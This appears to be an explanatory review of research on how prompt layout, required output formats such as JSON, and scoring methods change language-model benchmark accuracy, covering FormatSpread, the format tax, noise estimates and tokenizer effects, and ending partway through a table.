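# How prompt formatting and required output formats change the answers of language models

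## Prompt format, output format and how answers are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, it writes a response one small piece at a time. The response depends on what the prompt says and often on its layout. For example, a model may answer a question correctly when a colon follows the word "Question" but incorrectly when a dash does. A model may also solve a problem in ordinary prose but get it wrong when it has to answer in a machine-readable format such as JSON.

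Researchers have reported such effects since at least 2021. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared equivalent layouts across more than 50 tasks and found that changing the layout could change one model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that requiring an output format lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) it tested. Three of the four closed models it tested lost little or no accuracy when the researchers only asked for the format.

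Such results may be evidence that the model handles the form and content of an answer in the same computation, depending on what the experimenters changed and how they decided that an answer was right.

### Tokens, templates and few-shot prompts

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, spaces and line breaks from a fixed vocabulary. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run uses all the preceding tokens, including those the model generated.

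A model receives colons and capital letters in the same stream as the words of the question, and any of them can shift its output probabilities, so some sensitivity to layout is unsurprising. But people also take in typeface and meaning through the same eyes, and they rarely change an answer because of the font. The shared input therefore doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for both layout and meaning.

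Experimenters seldom type each prompt by hand. They write a template with empty slots and fill the slots from a list of questions. Here is one question in two templates that differ only in a separator and in casing:

```
Question: What is the capital of Italy? || Answer:
QUESTION - What is the capital of Italy? || ANSWER -
```

Sclar and colleagues call "Question" a descriptor, the colon or dash a separator, and the double bar between fields spacing. Templates for multiple-choice questions can also vary in other ways, such as whether the options are labelled with letters or Roman numerals, and whether those labels are in round or square brackets. "Prompt format" means these choices. Sclar and colleagues count two formats as equivalent only if they have the same structure and descriptors, so changing "Question" to "QUESTION" keeps the formats equivalent, but changing it to "Query" does not.

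Much of the literature on "prompt sensitivity" doesn't separate layout from wording. For instance, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase their prompts in *Flaw or Artifact?*, and their 12 templates differ in both the wording of the instruction and the option labels. A paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly, so a result about paraphrases doesn't necessarily apply to layout.

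Many experiments, including those of Sclar and colleagues, use few-shot prompts. Such a prompt opens with an instruction, continues with a handful of solved examples, and ends with the new question and an empty slot for its answer. The examples show the model both the task and what an answer should look like. Because the examples and the new question follow the same template, a small change to it is repeated throughout the prompt. With five examples and two fields in each, a new separator appears in twelve places, including two in the new question.

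Sclar and colleagues use the spread, the highest accuracy across equivalent formats minus the lowest, to measure how much the prompt format matters for one model on one task. The spread can be zero even when many answers change. For example, if a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in each of two formats, but the 30 errors fall on entirely different questions, 60 answers have changed between right and wrong. Such a change, when only the format differs, is a flip. To count flips, researchers have to compare the two runs question by question.

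### Requiring a form for the answer

A researcher can also prescribe the form of the response without changing the layout of the question. Software that uses a model's output often needs a prescribed format. A program that books flights, for example, has to find the date in a known place. JSON puts names and values in pairs inside braces, and XML does the same with tags. Markdown and LaTeX mark up documents with headings and commands. A schema lists the fields that a structured output must contain, with their types and nesting.

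In Lee and colleagues' mathematics tests, the schema had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, so a response looked roughly like `{"reasoning": "…", "answer": "10"}`. They compared the accuracy of these responses with that of free-form answers, for which the prompt mentioned no format. The format tax is the free-form accuracy minus the accuracy with a required format. Unlike the spread, it can be negative, which means the format improved accuracy.

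A developer can ask for an output format or enforce it. Asking means adding an instruction to the prompt, perhaps with the schema or a few examples. This changes what the prompt says, so it isn't a change of prompt format in the narrow sense above. Enforcement can be more or less strict. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes an earlier "JSON mode", which made the model more reliable at producing valid JSON but didn't guarantee any particular schema, and a newer feature that makes the output match the schema the developer supplies.

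Developers usually enforce a format with constrained decoding. Before each token, a program works out which tokens the format allows next and sets the probability of every other token to zero. The software then picks from those that remain. In an example from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), once the model has written the opening brace of a JSON object, only two tokens are allowed: a quotation mark, which starts a field name, and a closing brace, which ends an empty object. The model cannot write "Let" there, even if it gave that token the highest probability. Output that follows these rules to the end fits the format but may still be wrong, and *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) treats correct structure and correct meaning as separate things to measure. Blocking tokens also doesn't change the probabilities the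 model itself assigns, so XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding*, a page from the manual of one such program, recommends that developers describe the format in the prompt as well.

A model writes each field's name before its value, so the name is part of the text it reads when it chooses the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) concludes from this that a valid schema need not be neutral in meaning, even when the model follows it perfectly.

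### Three ways to score one response

Suppose the question about Italy has four options, A for Milan, B for Turin, C for Rome and D for Naples, and the model, decoding greedily, responds, "A possible answer could be C." That sentence comes from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025). Three common scoring methods give three different results for it.

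Probability ranking usually ignores the sentence and compares the probabilities of the four letters as the first token of the response. Because the model was about to write the article "A", the letter A ranks highest, and the answer is recorded as Milan and marked wrong. Answer extraction searches the text with fixed rules. A rule that looks for the phrase "Final answer:" would record no answer, one that takes the first capital letter standing alone would return A, and one that takes the last would return C. In judge scoring, a second language model is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and is asked whether the response is correct. A sensible judge should mark this one correct.

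Probability ranking, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, became standard because it avoids having to interpret the model's written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that early models such as GPT-3 were poor at following instructions, and that the text they wrote after a question was often impossible to interpret as an answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) still favours the method because it needs no parsing and gives the same score on every run.

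In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways to score multiple-choice answers. Symbol scoring compares the probabilities of the option letters. Hybrid scoring also shows the model all the options, but compares the probabilities of their full texts, adjusted for length. Cloze scoring shows the question with one option at a time. In their tests, changing the scoring method could substantially reorder a leaderboard of 11 models.

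The more serious problem with ranking is that a model tuned for conversation may not be about to answer at the point where the letters are ranked. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the top-ranked letter with the answer that six such models then wrote. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two differed on 51.4% of questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Its accuracy was 34.9% by ranking and 41.0% by the written text. For Mixtral, the strongest of the six, the two differed on 9.0% of questions, and accuracy was nearly the same by either method. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) still found a large gap across 36 more recent open-weight models, whose average MMLU accuracy was 39.9% by ranking and 59.4% when they wrote only a final answer. Reasoning can't explain this gap, because neither method left room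 for it.

Extraction can fail in finding the answer or in comparing it with the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told every model to end its response with "Final answer:" and the answer. On open-ended mathematics, parsing failed on more than 60% of the responses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The larger Gemma 3 models had almost no parsing failures on questions about a passage, but extraction still put their accuracy 27 to 31 points too low, often because the answers were wordier than the reference. In their own mathematics tests, Lee and colleagues found correct answers that were marked wrong, such as "10%" where the reference was 10 and "864" where the reference included square inches. They also describe a response that the extractor accepted even though it mentioned the correct value, −2, only along the way and gave 1 as its final answer.

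A judge handles most of these cases, but it adds another language model to the measurement. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 11 human annotators agreed with the judge on 97.5% of 3,212 responses, all of them to questions with a definite right answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends dropping the answer options, so that the model answers from the question alone and a second model checks whether the answer matches the reference.

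When there is no reference answer, a judge's scores may depend on how the answer is formatted. Lee and colleagues checked for this when they used a judge to rate essays written in LaTeX. The scores did not change meaningfully when they removed the markup.

### The shared-computation hypothesis and its rivals

The shared-computation hypothesis holds that the internal processing that handles format also helps to determine content, so changing one disturbs the other. If one process determined the content and a separate one formatted it, a change of format should leave the answer unchanged. In a weak sense the hypothesis is close to trivial, since every token passes through the same network. The stronger claim, which is worth testing, is that when a format changes an answer, it does so by interfering with the processing that works the answer out.

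A difference in accuracy between two formats is what the hypothesis predicts. Several duller explanations predict it too.

Changing a prompt's format may change the score without changing the answer. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from probability ranking and rigid matching, which mark a correct answer wrong when it is worded unexpectedly. If scoring were the only cause, the differences would disappear under a good judge. Scoring can also exaggerate the effect of output formats. When Lee and colleagues replaced extraction with a judge in their mathematics tests, the average format tax fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the scoring.

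Another possible explanation is that the format left less room to reason. Models do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps, and a required format can shorten or remove those steps. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 73.6% when models could reason before a final line and 43.1% when they had to write only that line. Most formats are less restrictive, but Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions. People also make more mistakes in long division without scratch paper, but this doesn't show that handwriting and arithmetic are the same ability. If this explanation is right, the loss should disappear once the model can reason first, either in a separate trace before its visible answer (thinking) or in a free-form answer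 that a second step converts to the required format (two-pass answering).

When a developer enforces a format, the decoder may block the answer the model would otherwise have given. Constrained decoding checks only whether the next token is allowed, and an allowed token can still lead to a different answer. XGrammar's manual downplays this problem, arguing that the constraint has no effect when the model would have written a correct response anyway. If constrained decoding explains a drop in performance, the drop should appear when the developer enforces the format but not when the developer only asks for it.

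A format may also add a constant bias, raising the probability of one option on every question. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they gave the largest Llama 2 chat model survey questions with a sample layout that happened to end in "Answer: C". Probability ranking selected C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt instead told the model to begin with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. A constant bias toward C changes the answer only on questions where C was already close to being the top choice. It doesn't change how the model interprets the question, so a researcher who measured the bias could subtract it and recover the original choices.

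Several of these can operate in the same experiment. A demand for JSON can shorten the reasoning, cause extraction errors and constrain the decoder all at once. Changing a separator or the casing of a label in the prompt involves no constrained decoder, and when the researcher scores by probability ranking, the model writes no reasoning for the format to shorten. In that case, the main alternative explanations to rule out are the scoring method and constant bias.

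## Experiments that change only separators, casing and spacing

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues ran a large experiment that changed the layout of few-shot prompts but not their wording. They used LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, which have long been superseded, so the accuracies are out of date. The design is still useful because its main scoring method, probability ranking, rules out constrained decoding and shortened reasoning as explanations for the results.

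### A grammar of equivalent formats

The researchers wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a descriptor, a separator and a slot for the text, and spacing joins one field to the next. Lists of options need a few more parts. Each item has a word such as "Option", a gap, a number in some style and a wrapper around the number, such as round or square brackets. These two lines have the same descriptor and the same content:

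```
Option (A): Milan, Option (B): Rome
OPTION I. - Milan || OPTION II. - Rome
```

Every part has a fixed list of permitted values, mostly taken from prompts people had written. The lists include four kinds of casing (as written, title case, capitals and lower case), four gaps between the word and its number (none, one space, two spaces, a tab) and six number styles. The researchers confirmed that the grammar could generate the formats of more than 100 existing tasks.

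The study compares only formats with the same structure and descriptors as the task's original format, and further conditions keep the variants coherent. If the original has the same separator in every field, the variants must too. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the labels in the instruction change to match. The grammar also rules out layouts in which a field's text starts on a new line but the next field follows on the same line as that text.

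Some of the remaining formats look odd. For example, the separator can be a double colon, and a passage that ends in a full stop can be followed directly by the format's semicolon. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge this and report large effects both with and without these oddities. A human reader would take all the variants to mean the same thing, but would be more likely to type some than others.

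### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst formats

Measuring a spread exactly would require scoring every format on every item. With 320 formats and 1,000 items, that means 320,000 model calls for one model on one task. Most of those calls would go to middling formats, which don't affect the spread, so the program FormatSpread concentrates on the candidates for best and worst formats.

It treats the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and must decide which lever to pull next. Here each format is a machine, and a pull means scoring that format on a small batch of items not yet used with it. The program chooses its pulls by Thompson sampling:

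1. Give every format the same initial estimate of its accuracy. The estimate is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters that work roughly like counts of right and wrong answers. Its centre is the accuracy of the task's original format. If that is 60%, the parameters are 7.5 and 5.
2. Draw one random number from each format's curve.
3. Take the format with the highest draw and score it on the next batch, say 20 items.
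4. Add the right answers to the first parameter and the wrong ones to the second. After 14 right answers out of 20, the parameters are 21.5 and 11. The curve now centres on 66% and is narrower.
5. Go back to step 2 and continue until half the budget is spent.
6. Spend the other half on finding the worst format, taking the lowest draw each time and keeping all the counts from the first half.

A format with few results has a wide curve, so a draw from it is sometimes extreme, and the format is then tested again. Once a format has many middling results, its draws are rarely extreme, so it is rarely tested again.

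On 31 tasks with 320 formats each, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value, using a budget of 51,200 scored items. With the same budget, dividing the items equally among the formats came within 4 points, and a related bandit method that uses a fixed confidence bound instead of a random draw came within 11. FormatSpread needs the model's outputs but not its weights, so it also works on closed models. Running it on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

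### Spreads and reversed rankings

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. Of these, 19 were multiple-choice and 34 were other classification tasks. The researchers treated each task as having 1,000 items and left out tasks on which LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest LLaMA-2 model, got nothing right in a first check. Each prompt had one or five solved examples, picked at random once per task. The researchers kept the examples and their order fixed, since order can itself change accuracy. A line break always separated the examples. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the character between examples shifted accuracy by about 30 points.

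Most results use probability ranking. Some use exact prefix matching, a strict form of answer extraction that accepts a response only if it begins with the expected answer, ignoring case and spacing.

The first round tested ten sampled formats per task. The median spread across models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points, and the average was about 10. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the 76-point maximum came from LLaMA-2-13B. Spreads remained substantial with larger models, with five examples instead of one, and with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). Under prefix matching the median was higher, between 12 and 28 points depending on the model, partly because some formats made the model stop naming any valid option.

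In the second round, FormatSpread searched 320 formats per task with a limit of 40,000 scored items, an eighth of the number needed to score every format on every item.

| Model | Scoring | Median spread | Mean spread | A quarter of tasks reached | Largest spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-70B, one example | probability ranking | 17.1 | 22.1 | 29.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | prefix matching | 6.4 | 11.0 | 14.8 | 56.2 |

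The two rows use different scoring, but this probably doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 did better, because prefix matching gave larger spreads than ranking on the open models. The scoring may explain some of GPT-3.5's worst results, though. On a five-option task, GPT-3.5 scored 30% when the labels looked like "A)" and 1% when they looked like "[a]". Guessing would score about 20%, so the 1% suggests that the scorer failed to recognise the answers.

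Ranking can't fail in that way, since it always picks a valid option, yet LLaMA-2-70B also had scores far below chance. Its largest spread was on a two-choice task, where it scored 92% in the best format and 4% in the worst. A model that couldn't do the task would score about 50% if the labels were balanced. So either the model had a constant bias, choosing one label when nearly all the right answers had the other, or it could tell the choices apart and systematically picked the wrong one. The second would mean that the layout changed which question the model was in effect answering. That is much closer to what the shared-computation hypothesis predicts, but the accuracies alone don't show which explanation is right.

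The researchers also tested whether changing the format could change which of two models scored higher. They took cases in which one model led by at least 2 points under some format, and counted how often the other led by at least 2 points under a different format. This reversal occurred in 14.1% of cases for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and in 14.0% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. A benchmark that uses one format for all models can therefore favor one model over another.

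There is also no good format that could serve as a standard across models. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same format won on both models only 61% of the time.

### What a single edit does

Some of the largest changes followed from one small edit, applied throughout the prompt. These examples are all scored by probability ranking:

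| Task | Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| task280 | replace the colon after each descriptor with a space | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| task317 | add a space after the double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| task190 | label the sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| task904 | remove the space after the double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| task322 | change the descriptors from capitals to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
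| task279 | change the descriptors from title case to capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

Adding a space helped on one task and removing it helped on another, and the same was true of capital letters, so these results don't support any general advice about either.

In task280, the model reads a short passage and has to say whether the stereotype in it (or the reversal of one) concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Guessing would give 25%, so a score of 4.3% is far below chance. The task draws on *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a dataset in which race accounts for nearly half of the examples and religion for about 7%. If task280 has similar proportions, a model that always answered "religion" would score about 7%, close to 4.3%. A colon that biases the model toward one rare label could therefore produce most of this collapse without affecting how the model reads the passage.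 This is a guess, since Sclar and colleagues don't break the answers down by label.

The result also depends heavily on the scoring method. Under prefix matching, the order of the two formats reverses, and the version with the colon scores 61.2% while the version without it scores 33.2%. So the result doesn't show that colons reduce the model's ability to do the task. GPT-3.5's score on this task hardly varied, from 80% in the worst format FormatSpread found to 85% in the best.

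Changes this large are unusual. The researchers made 30 random single edits on each of the 53 tasks. 11% of the edits moved accuracy by 5 points or more under probability ranking, and 24% did under prefix matching.

To find out whether one can tell in advance which edits will matter, the researchers ran LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks with 500 random formats per task, scoring each format on 250 items. They grouped the formats by one feature at a time, such as the separator, and compared the groups' accuracies. They called a difference between two groups weak if the middle halves of their accuracies didn't overlap, and strong if the whiskers of their boxplots, which take in nearly all the formats, didn't overlap either.

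Separators were the best predictor of performance, with a weak difference between at least two of them on 43% of tasks and a strong one on 22%. The number style of the options came next, with weak differences on 45% of tasks and strong ones on 10%. The spacing between fields gave weak differences on 29% of tasks but strong ones on only 1%. Casing almost never predicted performance, though changing it moved the score on task322 by 10 points. Neither the brackets around an option's number nor the gap before it ever predicted performance. The effect of an edit seems to depend on the rest of the format, so the researchers couldn't give each character a fixed effect and add them up. No property of a task reliably predicted how much its scores varied between formats. Prompt length, for instance, was almost unrelated to this variation under probability ranking. A classifier could identify the format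 from the model's internal state.

A further experiment tested whether accuracy changes smoothly from one format to its neighbours. The researchers made one edit to a format and then another to the result, giving three formats in a row. They did this 300 times on each of 24 tasks and counted a triple as monotonic if accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both. On multiple-choice tasks 32.4% of triples were monotonic, and on the other tasks 33.6% were.

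Random ordering would produce those figures. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, and two of the six only rise or only fall, which gives 33.3%. If each edit had an independent effect, the second would continue in the direction of the first about half the time, and the figure would be nearer 50%. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the space of formats is not smooth, and that a step-by-step search for better formats would do poorly. FormatSpread therefore treats the formats as unrelated slot machines.

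This result is weaker evidence about the models than it looks. The researchers scored these triples by prefix matching on 250 items each. Under that scoring, three quarters of single edits moved accuracy by less than 5 points, and an accuracy near 50% on 250 items has a standard error of 3.2 points. If an edit only changes the outcome on a few borderline items, the three accuracies will again fall in random order. The figure of a third is therefore expected both if the effects of layout are chaotic and if most of them are too small to measure.

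### How much of a spread is noise

The same worry applies to the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. It can't be negative, so noise in the accuracies tends to make it larger.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model answering the same question differently and noise from the choice of test questions. Probability ranking involves no random draw, so the same prompt gives the same result each time. Any spread above zero therefore means that the layout changed at least some of the recorded answers. The choice of questions still matters when claiming that one format is better for the task in general. Two formats might be equally good overall and still differ on a given 1,000 items, because the model happens to get different borderline cases right with each format.

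Ten equally good formats would still differ in measured accuracy by chance. The simplest estimate of the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy treats the ten accuracies as independent measurements. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula that Miller (2024) recommends for right-or-wrong scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For 50% accuracy on 1,000 questions, this is 1.58 percentage points. The expected range of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is 3.078 standard deviations (O'Reilly, *Table of Control Chart Constants*), which here is 4.9 points. So a spread of about 5 points over ten formats needn't mean that any of them is better than the others.

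*Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) describes how the constant keeps growing with the number of draws, though ever more slowly. For 320 draws it is about 5.8, which would put the expected range from noise at 9.2 points. The spread from real differences between formats grows in the same way. If ten formats have a spread of 7.5 points, 320 formats from the same bell-shaped distribution should have a spread of about 14. Most of the gap between the 7.5 points of the first round and LLaMA-2-70B's 17.1 in the second could therefore come from looking at 32 times as many formats, so it isn't evidence that the larger model was more sensitive. In the researchers' own data, going from 10 to 20 formats would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

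But 4.9 points overstates the noise, because Sclar and colleagues tested all the formats on the same items. If the 1,000 items happen to be easy, all ten accuracies rise together and the spread stays the same. Miller gives the general rule for two sets of scores on the same questions. The variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so the more the two sets rise and fall together, the less noise remains. That noise comes only from flips, the items answered correctly under one format and incorrectly under the other. If any two of the ten formats give different results on 10% of the items, the expected range from noise falls from 4.9 points to 2.2.

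The overlap between formats will vary by task, but comparisons between different models provide a useful benchmark. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores was usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. If the scores were independent, it would be twice as large. A single model under two layouts will normally agree with itself at least as often as two different models agree with each other. If it agreed only that often, ten equally good formats would have an expected range of 3.4 points. The median range of 7.5 points is more than double that, so the typical effect on these older models was real but fairly modest, at roughly 7 points over ten formats after removing the noise.

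The evidence for GPT-3.5 is less certain. With the same overlap, 320 equally good formats would have an expected range of about 6.5 points by chance, and GPT-3.5's median spread was 6.4. The comparison is rough because FormatSpread scores most of the 320 formats on only some of the items and accuracy on many tasks is far from 50%. Still, on half of the tasks, the formats may have been equally good for GPT-3.5 and differed only in which borderline items it got right. Chance is much less likely to explain the spreads of 14.8 points or more on a quarter of the tasks.

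For the reversed rankings, the researchers did test for chance, using McNemar's paired test. It counts only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, which two equally good models should split about evenly. A 2-point lead on 1,000 items could come from a 60–40 split of 100 such items or a 210–190 split of 400. The one-sided p-value is about 0.03 in the first case and about 0.17 in the second, where chance could plausibly explain the lead.

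Among the reversals between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, 76% were significant in both directions, meaning that one model was significantly better under the first format and significantly worse under the second. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, the figure was 47%. These doubly significant reversals made up about 11% and 7%, respectively, of the cases in which one model had led by 2 points. If the two models in a pair were equally good under both formats, two independent tests would produce such a reversal, in a given order, about once in 400 tries. The one-in-400 rate is not limited to cases with a 2-point lead, but the difference is large enough to make the reversals the most secure finding in the study.

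These tests compare models, so they don't apply to the spread between a single model's best and worst formats. FormatSpread picks the formats with the highest and lowest scores, which are extreme partly by luck, so an ordinary significance test on that pair would find a significant difference too often. Scoring the two formats again on new items would remove the problem.

Other measures don't depend on how many formats are sampled. One is the standard deviation of accuracy across formats, for which Sclar and colleagues report a median of about 4 points, from 500 formats on each of 30 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B. Each accuracy was measured on 250 items, so noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.2 points if it were independent across formats. Even that would leave real variation of about 2.4 points, because the noise is subtracted from the total as a variance. *Efficient multi-prompt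 evaluation of LLMs* (2024) proposes estimating the whole distribution of accuracies across prompt templates, along with its quantiles. A developer can then look up a model's accuracy under a typical template or an unfavorable one.

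## Repeats with other templates and newer models

Since Sclar and colleagues published their results, other researchers have tested changes to the markup of whole prompts or to a single character between the examples. They have also rerun the original experiment on models from 2024 and 2025.

### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, built prompts from five parts: a persona for the model, instructions, examples, a description of the required answer and the user's question. They wrote each prompt in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, a format that shows structure with line breaks, dashes and indentation. A much shorter prompt would look like this in Markdown and in JSON:

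```
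## Instructions
Answer with one letter.
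## User Question
What is the capital of Italy? ...
```

```
{"Instructions": "Answer with one letter."}
{"User ask": "What is the capital of Italy? ..."}
```

The tests covered two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4, all from 2023. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 did best with JSON (59.7%) and worst with Markdown (50.0%). Both versions of GPT-4 did best with Markdown (about 81%) and worst with JSON (77.8% for one and 73.9% for the other).

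GPT-4 was also steadier on several other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 40.2% with plain text and 59.8% with JSON, while the newer GPT-4 stayed between 82.9% and 86.6%. But the older GPT-4 fell from 76.2% with plain text to 22.0% with JSON. He and colleagues read its responses and found that it had usually written out its reasoning and then stopped without writing any code, so the 22.0% doesn't measure how well it could program.

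The detailed results contain no gap as large as the study's best-known figure, a variation of up to 40% in GPT-3.5's performance on a code translation task. GPT-3.5's widest gap on translation was 18% in relative terms, from 66.5 to 78.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. When translating C# to Java, one GPT-4 version varied by 15 BLEU points and GPT-3.5 by 9.

He et al. meant to keep the content of the prompts constant, but it varied slightly. For the task of extracting names from financial documents, the published YAML prompt lacks a sample answer and the instruction for documents without names, both of which the other three versions include. GPT-3.5 did worst with YAML on this task (24.6%, against 37.2% with plain text), and the missing lines may explain some of that gap. GPT-4 did best with YAML, so the omission can't have hurt it much.

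The researchers also counted how often a model gave identical responses in two formats. GPT-3.5 did so on only 16% of MMLU questions when the formats were Markdown and JSON. But even two unrelated sets of answers, with accuracies of 50% and 60%, would both be right on about 30% of questions and so agree on them. The low figure therefore probably reflects differences in wording as well as in the chosen option.

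### One character between the examples

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, from researchers at Meta and New York University, is about a much smaller change. They varied only the character that separates one solved example from the next, using a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. All the models had instruction tuning. The table gives the spread over the thirty separators on three multiple-choice tests, in percentage points:

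| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

(The researchers' own summary gives 23.5 for Qwen on MMLU, because it overlooks the dollar sign, which had the lowest score.)

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't produce spreads as large as those in the first column. ARC-Challenge has fewer than 1,200 questions, and its two smallest spreads are no larger than chance would be expected to produce with thirty equally good separators.

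A large spread can also come from a single separator whose score is far from the rest. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the 30 separators, and 65.0% with the question mark. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 69.7% with the line break and between 59.2% and 61.8% with the others. The MMLU scores are more evenly scattered, so the choice of separator mattered more generally on that benchmark.

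GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points. Its accuracy was 33.0% with the question mark, 48.9% with the colon and between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28. The researchers scored the open models by probability ranking but used answer extraction for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities they needed. The standard extraction rules failed, so they wrote their own. A remaining extraction problem could explain the two lowest scores.

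The researchers also report that changing the separator can put any model at the top of the ranking. Their full MMLU results for the three small models support a weaker claim. When all three use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five, including the line break. Llama never leads, and could come first only if it had a good separator and the other two had bad ones.

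Some of these accuracies are strangely low, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama's 34% to 52% on MMLU. The researchers also further tuned a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama on a public set of instructions and responses. It scored between 57.0% and 58.1% across the thirty separators. A second copy, tuned with randomly chosen separators, scored between 54.3% and 56.5%.

The researchers consider training with random separators a failure because it didn't consistently improve on ordinary tuning. But after the extra tuning, the small model's spread was only one or two points, compared with 16 to 29 for the other models. The researchers don't report its spread before that tuning, so the tuning may have removed the sensitivity, or the model may never have had much. Either way, large spreads aren't inevitable in models this size. They may depend on how well a model's training suits prompts that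 put several examples and a question in one user message.

Another remedy was to add a line to the prompt that names the separator. This raised Qwen's average MMLU accuracy from 49.7% to 63.9%, and the 8-billion Llama's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. The added line didn't reliably reduce the spread, which on CommonsenseQA fell from 40.0 to 17.9 points for the 70-billion Llama but rose from 29.1 to 46.4 for the 8-billion one.

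*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* also tests how the separator affects the model's processing. The prompt lists pairs of keys and values, and the model has to return the value for one key. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The researchers then removed parts of the prompt to measure how much each part influenced the output. The correct key influenced the output 25% more when line breaks separated the pairs than when spaces did.

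So the separator changed how strongly the relevant content affected the answer, as the shared-computation hypothesis predicts. But a separator in a list of pairs also marks where one pair ends and the next begins. A space marks this badly, so a person skimming the same list might also pick the wrong value.

### How a trailing space changes the tokens

Some layout effects begin in the tokenizer, which cuts the prompt into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Rome" with a space in front and "Rome" without one are different tokens.

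If a prompt ends in "Answer:" and the answer is Rome, the natural next token is " Rome", which includes the space. If the prompt ends in "Answer: ", the trailing space usually becomes a separate token, and the model has to continue with "Rome". The tokenizer nearly always merged the space with the word in the training data, so the model has rarely seen a lone space followed by a word and may add a second space or continue with something unrelated. A few-shot prompt makes the mismatch worse, because the solved examples contain the merged token and only the last line ends in a lone space.

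In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect with line breaks. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models on Python code, using the same architecture and a similar amount of computation for each. The first model reads tokens. The second reads bytes, the basic units in which a computer stores text, so it needs no tokenizer. They trained the third mostly on tokens, with a tenth of the samples as bytes, but it reads only bytes when in use.

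The researchers removed any spaces and line breaks from the end of each HumanEval prompt and then added one of eight endings, none of which changes the meaning. All eight include a line break, so they didn't test a lone space. These are the percentages of problems solved with no ending and with five of the eight:

| Ending | Token model | Byte model | Mixed training, reads bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
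| none | 34.1 | 27.4 | 31.7 |
| line break | 3.0 | 26.8 | 34.1 |
| space, line break | 0.6 | 26.8 | 32.3 |
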